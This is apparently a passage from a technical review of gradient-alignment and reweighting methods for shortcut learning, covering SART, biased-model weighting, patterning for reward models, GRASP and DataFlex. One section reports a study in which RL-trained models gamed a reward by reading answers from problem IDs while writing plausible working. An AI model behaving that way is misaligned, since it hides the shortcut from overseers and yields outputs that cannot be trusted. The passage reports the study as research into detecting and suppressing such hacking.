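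If nearly all samples fall below the threshold, the formula makes the combined gradient perpendicular to the validation gradient. Yet SART learned the intended rules. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales each entry of the gradient, and SART recomputes the validation gradient only every five steps, so the actual updates are not exactly perpendicular. The code may also differ from the formula. It would be more natural to project only when the agreement is negative.

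SART also halves the gradient from the answer tokens for samples with an answer share above 0.5. The printed formula for this step starts from the original gradient instead of the projected one, so it is unclear how the halving combines with the projection.

### Results on three synthetic tasks

Cao and colleagues tested SART on a small transformer with four layers and 3.2 million parameters. Each task had 2,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test samples.

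| Task | Shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is a + b at least 10? | a ≥ 5 | a + b ≥ 10 |
| Does a company comply with a regulation? | revenue ≥ 5 | margin ≥ 5 and debt < 5 |
| Does one variable cause another? | correlation ≥ 5 | x ≥ 5 and z < 3, where z is a confounder |

The next table gives the averages over the three tasks. "Robustness" is accuracy on test samples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over five sampled answers. Data filtering removes samples that the network classifies with more than 90% confidence after a warm-up. Influence filtering removes samples estimated to be harmful. IRM, V-REx and Fishr look for rules that work equally well across several sets of training data.

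| Method | Robustness | Accuracy | Reasoning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART | 87.9% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Data filtering | 54.6% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Influence filtering | 47.7% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 36.0% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| V-REx | 34.9% | 72.1% | 60.6% |
| IRM | 34.4% | 73.3% | 61.5% |
| Self-consistency | 23.3% | 69.1% | 55.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 19.4% | 69.0% | 56.3% |
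| Standard training | 19.4% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 19.0% | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| Focal loss | 18.2% | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| Fishr | 16.7% | 68.1% | 56.3% |

SART's lead is large, but the validation data give it a major advantage. According to the paper, 70% of the training samples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the intended rule. If this describes how the samples were labelled, most training labels are wrong where the two rules disagree. With a and b drawn evenly from 0 to 9, the rules for the arithmetic task disagree on 25 of the 100 pairs, so 17.5% of the labels would be wrong. On those 25 pairs, a network that minimises the training loss should follow the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, shape always predicts the correct label.

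SART learns which rule is intended from 500 validation samples that all follow it. Just Train Twice, focal loss and Learning from Failure have no comparable source of information during training. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, training directly on those 500 samples, as last-layer retraining does. Cao and colleagues say that SART needs no extra human annotation, but outside a synthetic task, someone would have to know enough about the shortcut to build a validation set that excludes it.

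Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. With the same settings, SART's robustness is 87.9% in the main results but 74.2% in the search over 80 combinations of settings. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and gradient editing alone 40.5%, both below the 54.6% for data filtering, so SART's result depends on an unusually strong interaction between reweighting and gradient editing. SART was also slightly worse than data filtering at identifying shortcut samples. Its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, was 0.64, against 0.69 for data filtering.

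Training took about 2.5 times as long as standard training, but still only a minute per task on a laptop-class chip. This is weak evidence of how much compute a model a thousand times larger would need.

### Weighting by a biased model's confidence

A language-inference study avoids per-sample gradients altogether. The SNLI dataset asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "nobody" often give away a contradiction without the other sentence. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a biased model on the hypotheses alone and then gave each example the weight

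$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\,1.5}+\epsilon}$$

where $c_i$ is the biased model's highest probability for any label and ε is a small constant. The main model was ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters. Its accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for standard training, and its agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

This weight ignores the true label. If the biased model is confident and wrong, the example is bias-conflicting and should count for more, but its weight falls. The bias-conflicting score avoids this by using the probability of the true label. Product-of-experts training normally multiplies the two models' probabilities, but this method doesn't, despite the paper's title.

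The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the biased model exactly as often as the biased model is right, but Mathew gives that accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. If 45.8% is correct, the new agreement is close to that of a perfect model. If 57.7% is correct, agreement under standard training was already below that of a perfect model. By the formula, confidences of 0.38 and 0.91 should produce weights that differ by a factor of 3.7, but the reported weights differ by a factor of 10. The comparison of different exponents is labelled as simulated, so it is not evidence that 1.5 is the best choice.

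### Gradient direction in larger models

Tests on models with billions of parameters also suggest that a gradient's direction is more useful than its size. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them when their final answer passes a check. In the maths experiment, each problem's ID number was its correct answer. The model learned to use the ID number while still writing plausible working, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

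For each response, they computed the gradient on small added matrices in five layers, compressed it to 1,024 numbers and scaled it to a length of 1. They then split these "fingerprints" into two clusters and used a strong language model to decide, from 16 examples of each, which cluster contained the hacks. The gradient's original length would have been little use for this, since early in the maths run it averaged 0.23 for hacked responses and 0.24 for the others.

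To test the fingerprints as a filter, they stopped training before hacking became dominant, collected correct responses, and fine-tuned the model on a selected subset. The table gives accuracy on the real task. TRACE is a detector that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer.

| Training | Maths, 3B model | Code, 3B model | Logic, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
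| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

Stopping early accounts for most of the recovery in maths. The fingerprints beat TRACE by about nine of the 440 test problems in maths, though they did best on all three tasks. They have to be used early. In another comparison on maths, their F1 score fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 at step 20, when over 90% of responses were hacks and the two clusters no longer matched the two kinds of response. Limiting the calculation to five layers made it 3.6 times faster than using matrices in every layer, and about 43 times faster than using all parameters.

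Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid gradient methods partly because of the computation they require. They instead measure how concentrated the model's probabilities for the final answer are after each reasoning step, because models that take a shortcut tend to commit to an answer early. On a 3-billion-parameter model, their method checked a maths response in 0.35 seconds, compared with 3.82 for TRACE, with broadly similar accuracy. Their main comparison does not include gradient fingerprints, so we can't tell from it whether gradients are worth the extra computation.

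Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, change the gradients themselves. Their method, GRASP, addresses unwanted traits that a model picks up from its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the usual way and finds the main direction, $uv^\top$, in which each adapted weight matrix changed. It then starts again and removes that direction from every gradient G:

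$$G' = G - \langle G,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

SART removes the component along a direction that improves validation performance. GRASP instead removes a direction it has identified as unwanted. On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP eliminated the measured harmful answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced such answers about fivefold. In this setting, every training example carries the unwanted trait, so gradient alignment has no conflicting samples to balance.

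GRASP assumes that the trait produces a much larger average gradient than the task, because the trait is unlikely under the pretrained model. This is consistent with gradients being strong before a model has fitted its data. If the assumption fails, the main gradient direction could belong to the task, and GRASP would remove something useful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before removing it.

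### Reweighting the data for a reward model

Of the methods for language models, *patterning* is the most similar to the reweighting methods for images. A *reward model* learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Such models tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, without collecting new data.

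They measured the bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. In its Easy split, the better response is also the longer or more formatted one. In the Hard split it is the plainer one, and in the Normal split both have the same style. Easy and Hard therefore correspond to bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test samples.

The method samples many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data reasonably well. For each training pair z and benchmark split i, it computes a *susceptibility*:

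$$\chi_i(z) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_i,\; \ell_z - L\right]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_z$ the loss on the pair and L the average training loss. If a pair's loss rises and falls with the Hard loss across the copies, more than the average loss does, giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. For small alterations with covariance matrix Σ,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_i, \ell_z] \approx \nabla\phi_i^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla\ell_z$$

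so the susceptibility compares gradient directions much as SART's agreement does, without computing a gradient for every pair.

The user then chooses a target change dμ in the losses, and the method solves for the weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

Here $\chi^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities and α sets the strength. The main target was a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and the method swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. It then retrained the reward model on the reweighted data. A second target set separate goals for five domains, such as chat and code. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. All figures are averages over five runs.

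| Target | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three splits | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Splits by domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Normal accuracy fell slightly, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat but hardly changed on code. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

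The reweighting also lowered Easy accuracy on safety prompts that a model should answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently in part because of their length. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the overall gain on Hard.

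Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires another training run. However, the weights can be reused. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

### Validation gradients at 70 billion parameters

*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared training gradients with a validation gradient to select training data for a still larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. A model of this size is split across many processors, so the software reassembles the full gradients from pieces, and does so only at intervals to save time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 70.15% before fine-tuning to 72.72% after it, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the data selection. A test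 on Mistral-7B used a better baseline, training on the full dataset, which led to 39.4% accuracy compared with 45.2% for the selected data.

Liang and colleagues aimed to improve general accuracy and did not test for shortcuts. SART uses validation gradients to reduce the weight of shortcut samples, but this has been shown only on synthetic tasks with a 3.2-million-parameter network. None of these studies tests gradient alignment or PGD on a model that generates text.
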